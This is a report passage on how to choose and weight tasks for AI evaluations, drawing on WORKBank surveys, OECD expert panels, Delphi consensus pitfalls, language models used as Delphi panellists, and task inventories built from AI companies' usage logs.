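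A panel's makeup can have only a small effect on its average rating. If three of the six other doctors on the aneurysm panel had been vascular surgeons with similar views to the first three, the average appropriateness rating would have risen by only 0.2 points. That would change the outcome for cases near a cut-off but not for most of the list. The bigger danger is that a single summary rating hides disagreement between specialties. Herrin and colleagues conclude that this disagreement explains why the panel's ratings differed markedly from the guidelines of the surgeons' own societies. Publishing ratings by specialty would take an AI evaluator almost no effort and would let readers see whose views the weights reflect.

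### What workers want and what AI experts think feasible

WORKBank, a database from Stanford University, has ratings of the same tasks from workers and from AI experts. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, started with the 18,796 task statements in O*NET release 29.2 and kept a task only if it passed four filters:

- GPT-4o judged that the occupation mainly involves using computers.
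- GPT-4o judged that a person can do the task on a computer.
- O*NET had labelled the task as either core or supplementary to the occupation.
- Workers do the task more than monthly, according to O*NET.

The filtering left 2,131 tasks, or 11% of the original set, in 287 occupations. The prompt for judging an occupation allowed only a yes or a no, and a wrong "no" removed all of that occupation's tasks. The frequency filter excluded infrequent work, such as preparing an annual budget, however important it is.

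Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues recruited workers through LinkedIn, the survey platform Prolific and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They kept only the occupations for which they found at least ten people, which left 1,500 workers and 844 tasks in 104 occupations, or 40% of the eligible tasks. Which tasks remained therefore depended on how easy it was to recruit workers in each occupation. People on these sites may also be more used to digital tools than others in the same job.

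Workers rated only tasks they had done. After considering how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job, they rated how much they wanted an AI system to do it for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. When workers rated a task 3 or higher, their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69%). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, and some workers said they would accept help with project management but not with creating content.

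The expert ratings came from 52 AI researchers and engineers, who judged how well current systems could do each task. At least two experts rated each task, and their chance-corrected agreement was moderate, at 0.54.

Shao and colleagues then sorted the tasks into four groups:

| | Experts rate AI as capable | Experts rate AI as not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want automation | 43.1% | 12.7% |
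| Workers do not want automation | 31.6% | 12.6% |

For 44% of tasks, one rating is high and the other is low. (The table counts 56% of tasks as wanted, more than the 46.1% above, so it must use a lower cut-off.) One rating is of how much people want the task automated and the other is of how feasible they think that is, so the difference is not a disagreement about facts.

On another question, which comes closer to a direct comparison, both groups rated how much human involvement each task needs, from 1 (the AI system handles it alone) to 5 (it cannot function without continuous human involvement). They chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% and a lower level for about a quarter. Experts most often gave computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents a 1. Editors were the only occupation for which workers mostly chose a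 5.

Workers may know about difficulties that the experts overlook, or they may be protecting their jobs. They may also have used weaker AI systems than the experts had. The experts' ratings describe the systems of early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what is feasible now.

A more basic problem is that workers who do the same task disagree about automating it. Differences between tasks accounted for only 5% of the variation in ratings that remained after adjusting for personal characteristics such as age, income and attitudes to AI. The other 95% was disagreement between people rating the same task, or noise. With at most about eight ratings per task on average, this implies a reliability of roughly 0.3 out of 1 for a task's average rating. Reaching 0.8 would take about 76 workers per task. The database therefore supports broad statements, such as that artists are reluctant to automate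 their work, much better than it supports a ranking of individual tasks.

Shao and colleagues also analysed 238 tasks that they chose because raters agreed on them and because their average ratings were unusually high or low. They found that 40% of the variation in these ratings was between tasks, but choosing tasks this way would raise that figure even if the ratings were random.

WORKBank is also limited as a test of whether workers know their tasks best, because its task list came from O*NET. But the survey also asked people to describe their work aloud, and Shao and colleagues suggest that the recordings could reveal tasks missing from O*NET, particularly new ones that arise as people start to use AI. Checking a model's draft is one such task. This complicates the premise that an evaluation should cover the work as people do it, because a tool that changes the work can make the task list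 out of date.

### Computer scientists as judges at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relied on a different group of experts. Its AI and the Future of Skills project asked computer scientists whether AI could pass tests made for people, including the OECD's own tests of adults' literacy and numeracy and of school students' science. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the project's methods, explain that it used these tests because existing AI benchmarks seemed too narrow and missed skills that matter in people. In effect, the designers of the human tests had already decided what to cover, so the computer scientists only had to judge how well AI would do.

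The project began with a core group of 10 to 15 experts. To see whether a larger panel would give different results, the team invited 170 more computer scientists to judge the science test. The core group had recommended 119 of them, and the team found the other 51 through sources such as laboratory websites and conference lists. Only 44 answered the first email, and 18 completed the survey. Fifteen of 19 graduate students also completed it. Of these 33 participants, only five were experienced researchers whom the core group had not recommended. More than half of those offered €800 finished the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship of a report. Industry experts were often reluctant to take part because of business secrecy.

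The experts' ratings varied considerably in every study. Baret and colleagues give few figures but report that kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was generally low. From the 2016 pilot to the 2021 and 2022 studies, agreement improved on literacy questions but not on numeracy questions.

One reason was specialisation, since an expert on language might not know what the latest vision systems could do. Another was that the experts had different ideas of what they were rating. Some judged whether AI could answer these particular test questions, and others whether it had the broader ability the questions represent. In this report's terms, they had different task universes in mind, so they could disagree about the rating even if they agreed about the technology. The OECD later gave experts a description of each test with sample questions, which reduced the confusion but did not end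 it.

After the survey, the experts met online for three hours and could then revise their ratings. None did, although many said during the meeting that they would now answer differently. The team found much more agreement in the discussion than in the ratings. The experts may have learned from each other, because they shared research that others had not seen. But they may also have felt pressure to agree, so agreement reached in discussion is weaker evidence than agreement in anonymous ratings.

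The OECD then shifted its focus from expert ratings to direct measures of AI performance, such as benchmarks and competitions. Repeating the surveys every few years would have been expensive, and the experts had already been relying on benchmark results for their judgments. The experts' main job became selecting and interpreting benchmarks, although the OECD still saw a use for their ratings where no direct measure exists.

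Returning to benchmarks did not remove the need to judge coverage. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo describe an early step in which students of AI and related subjects rated 36 benchmarks, competitions and datasets on 18 characteristics. One of these was coverage, meaning whether a test represents what it is meant to measure. The raters considered most of the tests representative and about 27% biased, but coverage was among the five characteristics on which they agreed least. On these five, they disagreed on a third to a half of the tests, partly because the tests' documentation often did not settle the matter. Only one of the 36 tests dealt with social or emotional skills. The OECD had turned to human tests partly because benchmarks miss skills that matter in people, so returning to benchmarks meant facing that problem again.

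### Which judgment suits which use

Practitioners should usually draft the task list, because they know parts of the work that outsiders would miss. Whether they should also decide everything else depends on what people will use the score for.

A clinic that wants software to write referral letters needs a test based on its own letters. The staff who write them should list the tasks, and the specialists who receive them can add omissions that cause problems later. The employer has a good claim to set the tasks' weights because it pays for the software, is responsible for its mistakes, and may be planning changes to the work that staff do not know about. But it may give too little weight to burdens on others, such as the time nurses spend correcting errors. Workers should therefore see the weights before the purchase and be able to challenge them.

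A forecast of AI's effects on jobs needs the widest list of tasks, weighted by how much time people spend on each. Workers are the best source for both, but their wishes should not decide which tasks to include. In WORKBank, almost a third of tasks were ones that experts thought AI could do and workers wanted to keep. A test that left them out would miss much of the potential conflict over jobs. Employers usually decide what to automate, so their plans matter too, but WORKBank surveyed only workers and AI experts. AI developers can say which abilities they expect to improve soon. The OECD's experience suggests that running AI systems is a better way to learn what they can do today than asking experts to guess.

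If the score is meant to show that a system is safe for patients, customers or job applicants, these people need the power to add tasks. A rule that requires every group to agree can exclude what the affected group cares about most, so strong support from that group should be enough to include a task. If others doubt the task's importance, evaluators can report its result separately. Clinicians or other practitioners would still have to turn a concern such as "suffering" into something that a test can measure.

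There is a case for giving developers a say in all three uses because they have seen how models fail, including in ways a nurse or a patient would not think of, such as inventing a reference. But developers also have the most to gain from an easy test. A reasonable compromise is to let them add tasks but not remove any.

Developers who choose tasks to guide their own research need not represent an occupation, and can reasonably concentrate on difficult or valuable work. But their priorities are a poor guide to what other people need. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in WORKBank and found most of them in software and business analysis. About 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers did not want automated, close to the 44% of tasks in the whole database that workers did not want automated, so the start-ups seem to have paid little attention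 to workers' wishes.

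## How expert consensus goes wrong

A well-chosen panel can still produce a poor task list. Panellists may agree only because they saw each other's answers, and organisers may set a cut-off that the ratings do not justify. Most of the evidence comes from core outcome sets in medicine, where a panel also has to shorten a long list.

### Conformity

If panellists' ratings converge after they see the group's answers, the panellists may have learned something, such as a consequence they had overlooked. But when the feedback is only numbers, they learn little except what others think. Someone who rated a task 4 and sees a group median of 8 may move to 7 out of self-doubt, or just to finish the survey.

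Critics since Harold Sackman, in *Delphi Critique* (1975), have suspected that much of Delphi's consensus comes from pressure to conform. Woudenberg's *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) found no evidence that the method was more accurate than others and attributed its consensus mainly to group pressure. Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) was more favourable, counting 12 studies in which Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate answers, two in which they did worse and two ties. Both sides could be right, because pressure towards the median improves accuracy when the median is closer to the truth than the answers of the people who give way. That defence is of little use for choosing evaluation tasks, because nobody knows the true answer.

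The best evidence on how feedback changes a list comes from three randomised trials run inside Delphi studies on bowel cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and surgery for cancer of the oesophagus (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016, *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*). Patients and health professionals rated between 34 and 93 items on a scale of 1 to 9. Before the second round, a random half of each group saw only their own group's ratings, and the other half saw both groups' ratings, shown separately. About 675 people completed both rounds.

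The two halves changed their ratings equally often but ended up with different lists. Depending on the study and the group, 3% to 22% of items passed the consensus rule in one half and failed it in the other. Patients and professionals who had seen each other's ratings agreed on whether to keep 74% to 94% of items, compared with 65% to 82% for those who had not.

In the bowel cancer study, patients gave "passing blood" an average rating of 7 in the first round, and professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who had seen only patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55% of those who had also seen the professionals' ratings. The threshold for keeping an item was 70%, so whether patients kept this one depended on which ratings they had seen.

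This looks like conformity, but ratings of another item moved the opposite way. Professionals rated lymph node removal higher than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' ratings were less likely to call it essential than those who didn't (56% against 74%). Chance probably explains some of these differences, because each half had only 42 to 44 bowel cancer patients. In groups that small, two percentages near 70% could easily differ by ten points. Schifano and Niederberger also cite a later randomised study by MacLennan and colleagues that did not confirm the effect.

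Brookes and colleagues recommend showing everyone each group's ratings because this may improve agreement. But if patients drop an item after learning that doctors care less about it, the list omits the kind of concern that the organisers invited patients to raise.

Showing panellists reasons instead of statistics may reduce the pressure to conform. In an experiment by Meijering and Tobi, which Brookes and colleagues describe, some panellists saw only other people's reasons, while the rest also saw statistics. Both groups changed their answers by similar amounts, but the reasons-only group agreed less with each other. A large majority may increase the pressure. Schifano and Niederberger report a study by Barrios and colleagues in which panellists were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement.

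Experts can reach a high consensus score because they share an opinion or because they give way easily, and the score alone cannot show which. In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) ran 1,000 simulations of a three-round Delphi study. The simulated experts' willingness to conform strongly affected seven of the nine measures of consensus, while the number of questions hardly affected any.

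Organisers can help readers judge this by publishing the first-round ratings, which panellists gave before seeing anyone else's. A task that 80% of the panel called essential in both rounds has better support than one that rose from 50% to 80%. The rise may still reflect learning, since the control group in RAND's early test converged without any feedback, but readers could at least see that ratings had changed and ask why.

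### Arbitrary thresholds

Many researchers declare consensus without first defining it. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. In 86 studies, the researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus, but they had specified a threshold in advance in only 42 of those.

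Reporting was still poor in the 287 newer studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, even though their review included only studies that defined consensus. In 36% of the studies, the researchers stated that they had chosen the definition beforehand. In 3% they had chosen it afterwards, and in 61% they did not report when they chose it.

As the example of referral letters showed, two reasonable rules can give opposite verdicts on the same ratings. Rules also differ in how they treat separate groups. Suppose ten patients and ten doctors rate the task "explain in a discharge letter when to stop each drug":

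- Patients: 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7
- Doctors: 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4

The table applies six rules that *How to reach agreement* (Webbe, Allin and colleagues, 2023) collected from published studies. Some of the rules also require that fewer than 15% of people choose 1, 2 or 3. Nobody does here, so that requirement is met.

| Rule for keeping the task | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than 75% of all panellists choose 7–9 | 80% | Keep |
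| Every group's median is between 7 and 9 | Patients 8.5, doctors 7 | Keep |
| More than 70% of every group, or 90% of any one group, choose 7–9 | Patients 100% | Keep |
| More than 70% of every group choose 7–9 | Doctors 60% | Drop |
| Every group's mean is above 7 | Doctors 6.5 | Drop |
| More than 90% of all panellists choose a rating above 7 | 55% | Drop |

The third and fourth rules differ only in whether one group's strong support is enough to keep a task. Choosing between them means deciding how much power each group should have, although the choice looks technical.

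Webbe and colleagues applied nine such rules to the final ratings from two studies, the neonatal study described earlier and one on gastroschisis, a birth defect in which the baby's intestines protrude through the abdominal wall. The strictest rule kept 5 of the 114 neonatal outcomes and the most lenient kept 44. For gastroschisis, the rules kept between 7 and 39 of the 87 outcomes.

The order of the outcomes was much more stable, with correlations above 0.9 between rankings by mean, by median and by percentage of high ratings. A panel's ratings can therefore show fairly well which tasks it considers most important, but not where the list should stop. Evaluators should publish the full ranking and present the cut-off as their own decision.

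RAND/UCLA panels measure agreement without requiring it, but their results also depend on how agreement is defined. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes two definitions. The first requires all ratings to fall in the same third of the scale (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9), while the second allows them to fall within any three neighbouring points. If eight members choose 7 or 8 and the ninth chooses 6, the panel agrees only under the second definition. Organisers may also discard one extreme rating, and without the 6 the panel agrees under both.

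### Long lists

Fixing the rule in advance prevents organisers from choosing a convenient one later, but it can leave them with too many items. Bakhbakhi, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *A Core Outcome Set for Stillbirth Care*, planned a 70% threshold, but after the second round more than 77 of about 108 outcomes would have passed. They raised the threshold to 75% and tightened a second condition, as their published protocol allowed, but 65 outcomes still passed.

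| Study | Outcomes rated in the last round | Passed the consensus rule | Final core set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stillbirth care | 108 | 65 | 8 |
| Gastroschisis | 87 | 27 | 8 |
| Neonatal care | 114 | 15 | 12 |

The stillbirth set also has 11 outcomes for particular kinds of study, such as those on later pregnancies. The neonatal list was short partly because its rule required every group to agree. Another study, *PAVFCOS*, covered fistulas in people with a surgically made bowel pouch. Of its 46 outcomes, 36 reached the final meeting, where seven patients and seven clinicians cut and combined them until seven outcomes remained.

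Panels rate so many items as important because panelists consider each item separately and can call any number of them essential. If a nurse is asked whether an AI system should be able to check a drug dose, write a handover note or spot a missing allergy record, the nurse has no reason to say no to any of them.

As a result, a small group in a meeting often makes most of the selections. More than 300 people completed the second round of the stillbirth survey, but groups of 14 to 31 met to reduce its 65 outcomes to the final set. Those meetings brought back the social pressure that anonymous rounds are supposed to avoid. Bakhbakhi and colleagues recognised the problem and first held a meeting for parents only, so they could speak without feeling intimidated by professionals.

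A long list is sometimes justified. All 65 outcomes may matter to bereaved parents, and an AI evaluation can include many tasks and give most of them a small weight. But experts have to write the tasks and often grade the results, which limits how many tasks an evaluation can include. Organisers could build that limit into the survey by asking each panellist to choose the 20 tasks they would keep or to divide 100 points among all the tasks. The points could also serve as the task weights.

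Long questionnaires may also make the ratings worse, as they can in job surveys. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which the order of the questions affected the ratings. Only 2% of the studies they reviewed reported randomising the order, although online survey software can do it automatically.

### Members who drop out

A panel can reach consensus because dissenters leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 13 of 20 panellists call a task essential. That is 65%, which falls short of a 75% threshold. If three of the seven who disagree leave before the next round, the same 13 people make up 76% of the panel and the task passes.

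Brookes and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests people with minority opinions are more likely to leave. Among the Delphi studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, panels that did not grow were on average 19% smaller in the last round than in the first, compared with 15% in the example. Losses range from 5% in the fistula study to 40% in the stillbirth study.

A high dropout rate does not necessarily change the list. Bakhbakhi and colleagues compared the first-round ratings of people who stayed with those of people who left, and found differences on only two outcomes. Both were about mental health, and both passed anyway. This is reassuring, but first-round ratings cannot show how the people who left would have responded to the feedback.

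Organisers can also reduce dropout. Many invite only people who answered the previous round, so a panellist who misses one questionnaire is excluded from all later rounds. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues, which Schifano and Niederberger describe, the response rate was 61% when everyone was invited to every round and 46% under the usual practice. Organisers can then repeat the analysis with the last known ratings of those who still leave. In the example above, this would put support back at 65% and show that the apparent consensus came from dropout.

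### Whether another panel would agree

Most teams run one panel, so they cannot tell how much the list depends on which experts joined. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested this for the RAND/UCLA method in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. For each of two procedures, hysterectomy and restoring blood flow to the heart, three separate nine-member panels judged the same cases.

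The panels agreed well on when the heart procedure was necessary, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83, but only moderately on when a procedure was inappropriate (0.52 for the heart procedure and 0.51 for hysterectomy). Other panels later rated such cases by post without meeting, and their ratings matched those of in-person panels about as closely (0.57 to 0.76). One method classified the operation as appropriate and the other as inappropriate in only 3 of 636 hysterectomy cases.

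For a task list, this suggests that a second panel would keep most of the clear choices and change many of the borderline ones. A simple probability calculation supports this. Suppose two teams each pick 12 family doctors at random and keep any task that at least nine call essential. If 95% of family doctors consider a task essential, both panels will almost certainly keep it. If 75% do, the panels will disagree about 46% of the time.

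The differences can be greater when the method also changes. Webbe and colleagues mention two childhood asthma projects that identified different outcomes. One used an expert panel, while the other combined a Delphi study with interviews of patients and parents.

Few evaluators have the resources to run three panels, but an evaluator with 40 panellists can split them at random into two groups of 20 before the first round. If the groups never see each other's ratings, they act as two small panels. The evaluator can then mark the tasks that only one group kept and check whether including them changes how the AI models rank.

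### Tasks that nobody proposed

Like Lawshe's ratio, any agreement figure describes only the tasks on the list. If a panel agrees on 57 of 60 listed tasks, its agreement is 95% whether the job consists of 60 tasks or 120. The ratings contain signs of conformity, thresholds and dropout, but no sign that a task was left off the list.

The stillbirth study shows how much a starting list can miss. Bakhbakhi and colleagues found 391 outcomes in 240 published studies, and interviews with 29 parents added another 298. They merged similar outcomes, which left 100 for the survey. In the interviews, parents raised isolation and the effect on their work, which published studies had not measured consistently. Both are now among the eight core outcomes. A panel that rated only outcomes from the literature might have agreed just as strongly on a worse set.

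Asking panellists for additions helps. Their suggestions added eight outcomes to the stillbirth list, and the other two lists in the table above grew from 75 to 87 and from 104 to 114 after the first round. In the neonatal study, though, Webbe and colleagues accepted new outcomes only in that round, so a panellist who thought of a missing outcome while reading the second questionnaire could not add it.

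A larger panel is less likely to miss a task only if its members overlook different things. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of thinking of a particular task. If 12 experts think independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. But if none of them has encountered the task, adding more people like them will not help.

Experts are especially likely to miss tasks that exist only because AI is in use. A clinic that starts using software to draft visit notes needs someone to check the drafts, and perhaps someone to decide which visits the software should not record. Doctors at clinics without such software have no reason to list either task, however well they know their jobs.

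Evaluators can estimate how many tasks expert panels have missed by using a method that biologists use to count animals. If one panel lists 80 tasks, a second lists 60, and 48 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100. The two panels have named 92 different tasks, so about eight are missing. This estimate assumes that the panels overlook tasks independently. If they tend to overlook the same ones, more than eight are missing, so eight is best treated as a minimum.

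Organisers need a different source to find tasks that every panel would miss. They can recruit people who already work with AI tools, watch them at work, and collect critical incidents from them. They can also accept new tasks in every round, although a task added in the last round will need an extra rating.

### Language models as panellists

Language models do not get tired or drop out, so some researchers have tried using them as Delphi panellists. The two studies below are about estimates and forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence on whether models could choose tasks for an evaluation.

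In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built panels from five copies of the same model, each with a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another copy acted as mediator and summarised the answers between rounds.

In the first test, the panels predicted how often an AI agent had succeeded on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. Across three benchmarks, panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other results would have been wrong by 12 to 20 points. This test shows that the models could estimate well, but not whether Delphi feedback helped, because the panels answered only once.

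Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In a study of how AI might help people develop malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one of the two human panels by 5.0 points on average, while the panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. The results were less consistent when the question was open-ended. For the number of groups that would carry out ransomware attacks with the help of the most capable AI system described, the median estimate was 30 from the human panel, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Opus 4.1. In the third study, on melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts'.

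Using models instead of people in a Delphi study saves a lot of time and money. Lorenz and Fritz cite an estimate of three to four months for a three-round study with people, who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Repeating the human studies with models took 5 to 24 minutes and cost about $2 to $76 per run. These figures exclude the work of writing the questions and briefing material, which the original researchers had already done.

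One question in the ransomware study shows why five copies of a model are not the same as five experts. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted an estimate of the average payment among victims who pay, but their wording was ambiguous. The human panel understood the question as intended. In both model panels, four of the five copies multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000.

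Feedback then made the Opus 4.1 panel worse. The only copy that had interpreted the question as intended lowered its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after the feedback showed that it was unusually high. The corresponding copy of GPT-5.1 kept its answer and identified the likely cause of the disagreement. Lorenz and Fritz could spot the error because they had human answers to compare against, and clearer wording fixed it. A team that used only models would have seen four of the five panellists agree.

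The personas added little variety. In the first round of the ransomware study, copies of the same model with different personas differed by 2.4 points on average, while different models with the same persona differed by 4.8. After feedback, the average difference fell to 0.5 points between personas but only to 4.4 between models. A panel of different models should therefore have a better chance of exposing errors, although models from different companies may still share some errors because they learned from similar text.

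*An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) used one small model, GPT-4o mini, in every role to forecast the development of generative AI. Bertolotti and Mari gave the simulated experts random nationalities, education and experience, and ran the five-round process three times. They did not check the forecasts against events or human experts. They considered the bandwagon effect negligible because the simulated experts do not differ in strength of personality. However, the Opus 4.1 copy that abandoned its answer did so after seeing only a summary of the other answers, which suggests that the effect does not depend on strong personalities.

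Newer models would probably misread fewer questions, but copies of one model would still tend to make the same mistakes. The greater concern for choosing tasks is that models' information about jobs comes mainly from what people have written, so they may all omit work that people rarely write down, such as noticing that a colleague has misunderstood an instruction. It is safer to have several different models suggest tasks before the first round and let people who do the work rate them. A poor suggestion takes each panellist a few seconds to rate, while a good one may add a task that the whole panel would have missed.

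## Task lists built from records of AI use

Companies that run AI systems can see what people ask for, so they can list tasks without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have published such lists, based on logs from their own products. New kinds of work can appear in these lists within months, whereas O*NET may take years to add them. But turning conversations into a published list takes several steps, and each step can lose or change information.

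### From a private conversation to a list of tasks

Suppose a family doctor pastes a blood test result into Claude and asks for a letter telling Mrs Novak, aged 71, that her potassium is high and she needs another test on Thursday. The steps below mostly follow Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), a tool for studying conversations without showing them to researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the tool.

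1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from a set period. Three studies of April and May 2026 used about 250,000 each, all from personal accounts. If the doctor had used a clinic's business account, the request could not have been in the sample.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers questions that researchers wrote in advance, such as what task the user is working on. Here it might answer "writing to a patient about an abnormal blood test", leaving out the patient's name and age.
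3. Some questions have fixed answers, which the software simply counts. Claude might label this conversation as work and its output as a document.
4. The software groups open-ended answers that are similar, and Claude names each group, perhaps "Draft letters to patients". In other studies, a model instead matches the conversation to an entry in O*NET, such as a statement about discussing test results with patients.
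5. The software drops any group with too few conversations or users, or merges it with another.
6. Employees read the names and descriptions of the groups and edit or remove any that could identify someone or teach people to get around Claude's safeguards. They do not see the doctor's request.

The fourth step is difficult because the model has no information about who the user is. The letter could equally match a statement about preparing correspondence, which belongs to medical secretaries. The newest edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, reports that managers made up 23% of the users who answered a survey, but that only 4% of sessions matched management tasks (Anthropic, 2026). Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other things, so the sessions matched to an occupation are a poor guide to what people in that occupation ask for.

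A model that has to choose a category will choose one even when none fits. For example, someone writing to their grandmother about her potassium could be counted as a physician at work. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to offer a "not applicable" option. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although about 10% of those on Claude.ai cover several topics. If a doctor asked for help with one task and then asked how to treat high potassium, only one of the two tasks would be counted.

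Minimum group sizes protect privacy but make rare tasks harder to see. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after outside testers linked one group to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. Larger minimums will remove or blur more uncommon requests, including some of the rare but serious tasks that job analysts try hardest to find.

There is fairly good evidence that simple labels are accurate. When Anthropic checked the tool by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. In a separate study of about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic found that the model's labels agreed with automatic records over 90% of the time on whether code had changed. The groups are less stable, because two runs on the same conversations produce different ones. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure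 how common something is and open-ended groups to find out what each category contains.

### The main inventories

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa et al., 2025) is the first edition of Anthropic's index. Claude sorted about a million conversations into a three-level hierarchy of O*NET tasks, according to *Where can AI be used* (2026), which compares the companies' methods. Computer and mathematical work was the largest field, with 37% of conversations.

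Anthropic has since changed much of the method. Earlier editions used seven-day samples, and the March edition drew on conversations from 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026). The June edition samples conversations every day. Daily sampling matters for seasonal work such as tax questions, which were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. A test based on the week of 14 April would contain far too much tax work, while one based on a week in May might contain hardly any.

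The June edition also sorts conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 categories. In chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Among work conversations, documents and reports were the most common at 20%, and explanations made up 9%.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's main study, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers consumer use of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. OpenAI says the sample was 1.5 million conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The researchers found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of use. Non-work messages grew faster than work messages and made up more than 70% by the end of the period.

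Microsoft's first study, *Working with AI* (2025), used about 100,000 American conversations with the free chatbot Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. Users' most common goals were gathering information and writing. Its successor, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), examines Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which people use at work, so it covers some of the business use missing from the other studies. Both match conversations to O*NET's intermediate work activities.

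Microsoft's researchers separate the user's goal from what Copilot does. In the doctor's case, the goal is to inform a patient and the action is to write a letter. The newer study found an average of 1.68 goals and 3.26 actions per conversation. The actions are closer to what a model would be tested on, but a list of actions alone would not show that the letter had to be clear to a worried 71-year-old.

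Google's inventory, ATLAS, is the largest. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження Google* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, ATLAS covers 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. Automated systems matched the work-related interactions to 4,000 tasks in 800 occupations. The article reports AI use in 70% of occupations, but for only 21% of the average worker's tasks. The 21% figure is probably the share of an occupation's listed tasks with recorded use, since logs of separate interactions don't capture everything a worker does.

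| Product | Period | Sample | Main categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, first edition | Winter 2024–25 | About 1 million conversations | O*NET tasks |
| Claude, June 2026 edition | Spring 2026 | Continuous sample | Over 30 kinds of output, and O*NET tasks |
| ChatGPT | 2022 to mid-2025 | 1.5 million conversations | Topics, and O*NET activities |
| Bing Copilot | January to September 2024 | About 100,000 conversations | O*NET activities |
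| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Published May 2026 | About 105,000 conversations | O*NET activities |
| Gemini and Google's AI search | April 2026 | 14.65 million interactions | O*NET-style tasks, and everyday activities |

### How much AI use is programming

The share of AI use that involves programming or other computing work ranges from 4% to 37%, depending on the study:

| What researchers counted | Share |
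|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages about computer programming, 2024–25 | 4% |
| Claude chat and Cowork conversations that mainly produced code or technical work, 2026 | About 17% |
| Claude use matched to computer and mathematical occupations, 2026 | About 30% |
| The same, in the first edition | 37% |

Part of the gap comes from who uses each product. About 30% of the Claude users in Anthropic's survey had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. The ChatGPT figure also includes personal messages. If 30% of messages were for work and these included all the programming messages, programming would make up 14% of work messages, still less than half of Claude's share in the first edition.

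The way researchers label conversations explains some of the remaining difference. If a programmer asks Claude what an error message means, researchers count the conversation as computing when they sort by occupation, but as an explanation when they sort by output. The 17% figure also leaves out Claude Code, where programming is concentrated. An evaluator could therefore use Anthropic's 2026 figures to justify devoting either a sixth or nearly a third of a test to programming.

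Such differences also appear between studies of a single profession. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published studies of scientists one day apart. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. In Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), data analysis was the most common task. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), it made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions.

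The two groups of scientists may have had different needs. OpenAI studied 1,819 people on a plan for academic researchers, while Anthropic studied 207,049 sessions from personal accounts. The units also differ. OpenAI's average weights every scientist equally, however many messages they send, but Anthropic's share of sessions gives more weight to heavy users.

### Requests, users, time and value

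Readers can easily mistake a task's share of requests for its share of work. Suppose ten people at a clinic send 200 requests to an AI system in a month. In the invented figures below, the last column is based on what the clinic would pay for each result.

| Task | Requests | Users | Working time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a medical term | 80% | 90% | 16% | 32% |
| Writing a referral letter | 18% | 40% | 36% | 18% |
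| Planning the on-call rota | 2% | 10% | 48% | 50% |

The rota accounts for only four requests, but each replaces two hours of work. A test weighted by requests would almost ignore it, while a test weighted by time or value would give it about half the score. (The users column adds up to more than 100% because people can do several tasks.)

Companies know the number of requests and users but have to estimate time and value. According to Anthropic, scientists spend an estimated 27.6% of their time on data analysis. Data analysis makes up a somewhat larger share of requests in ordinary Claude sessions and a much larger share in Claude Code.

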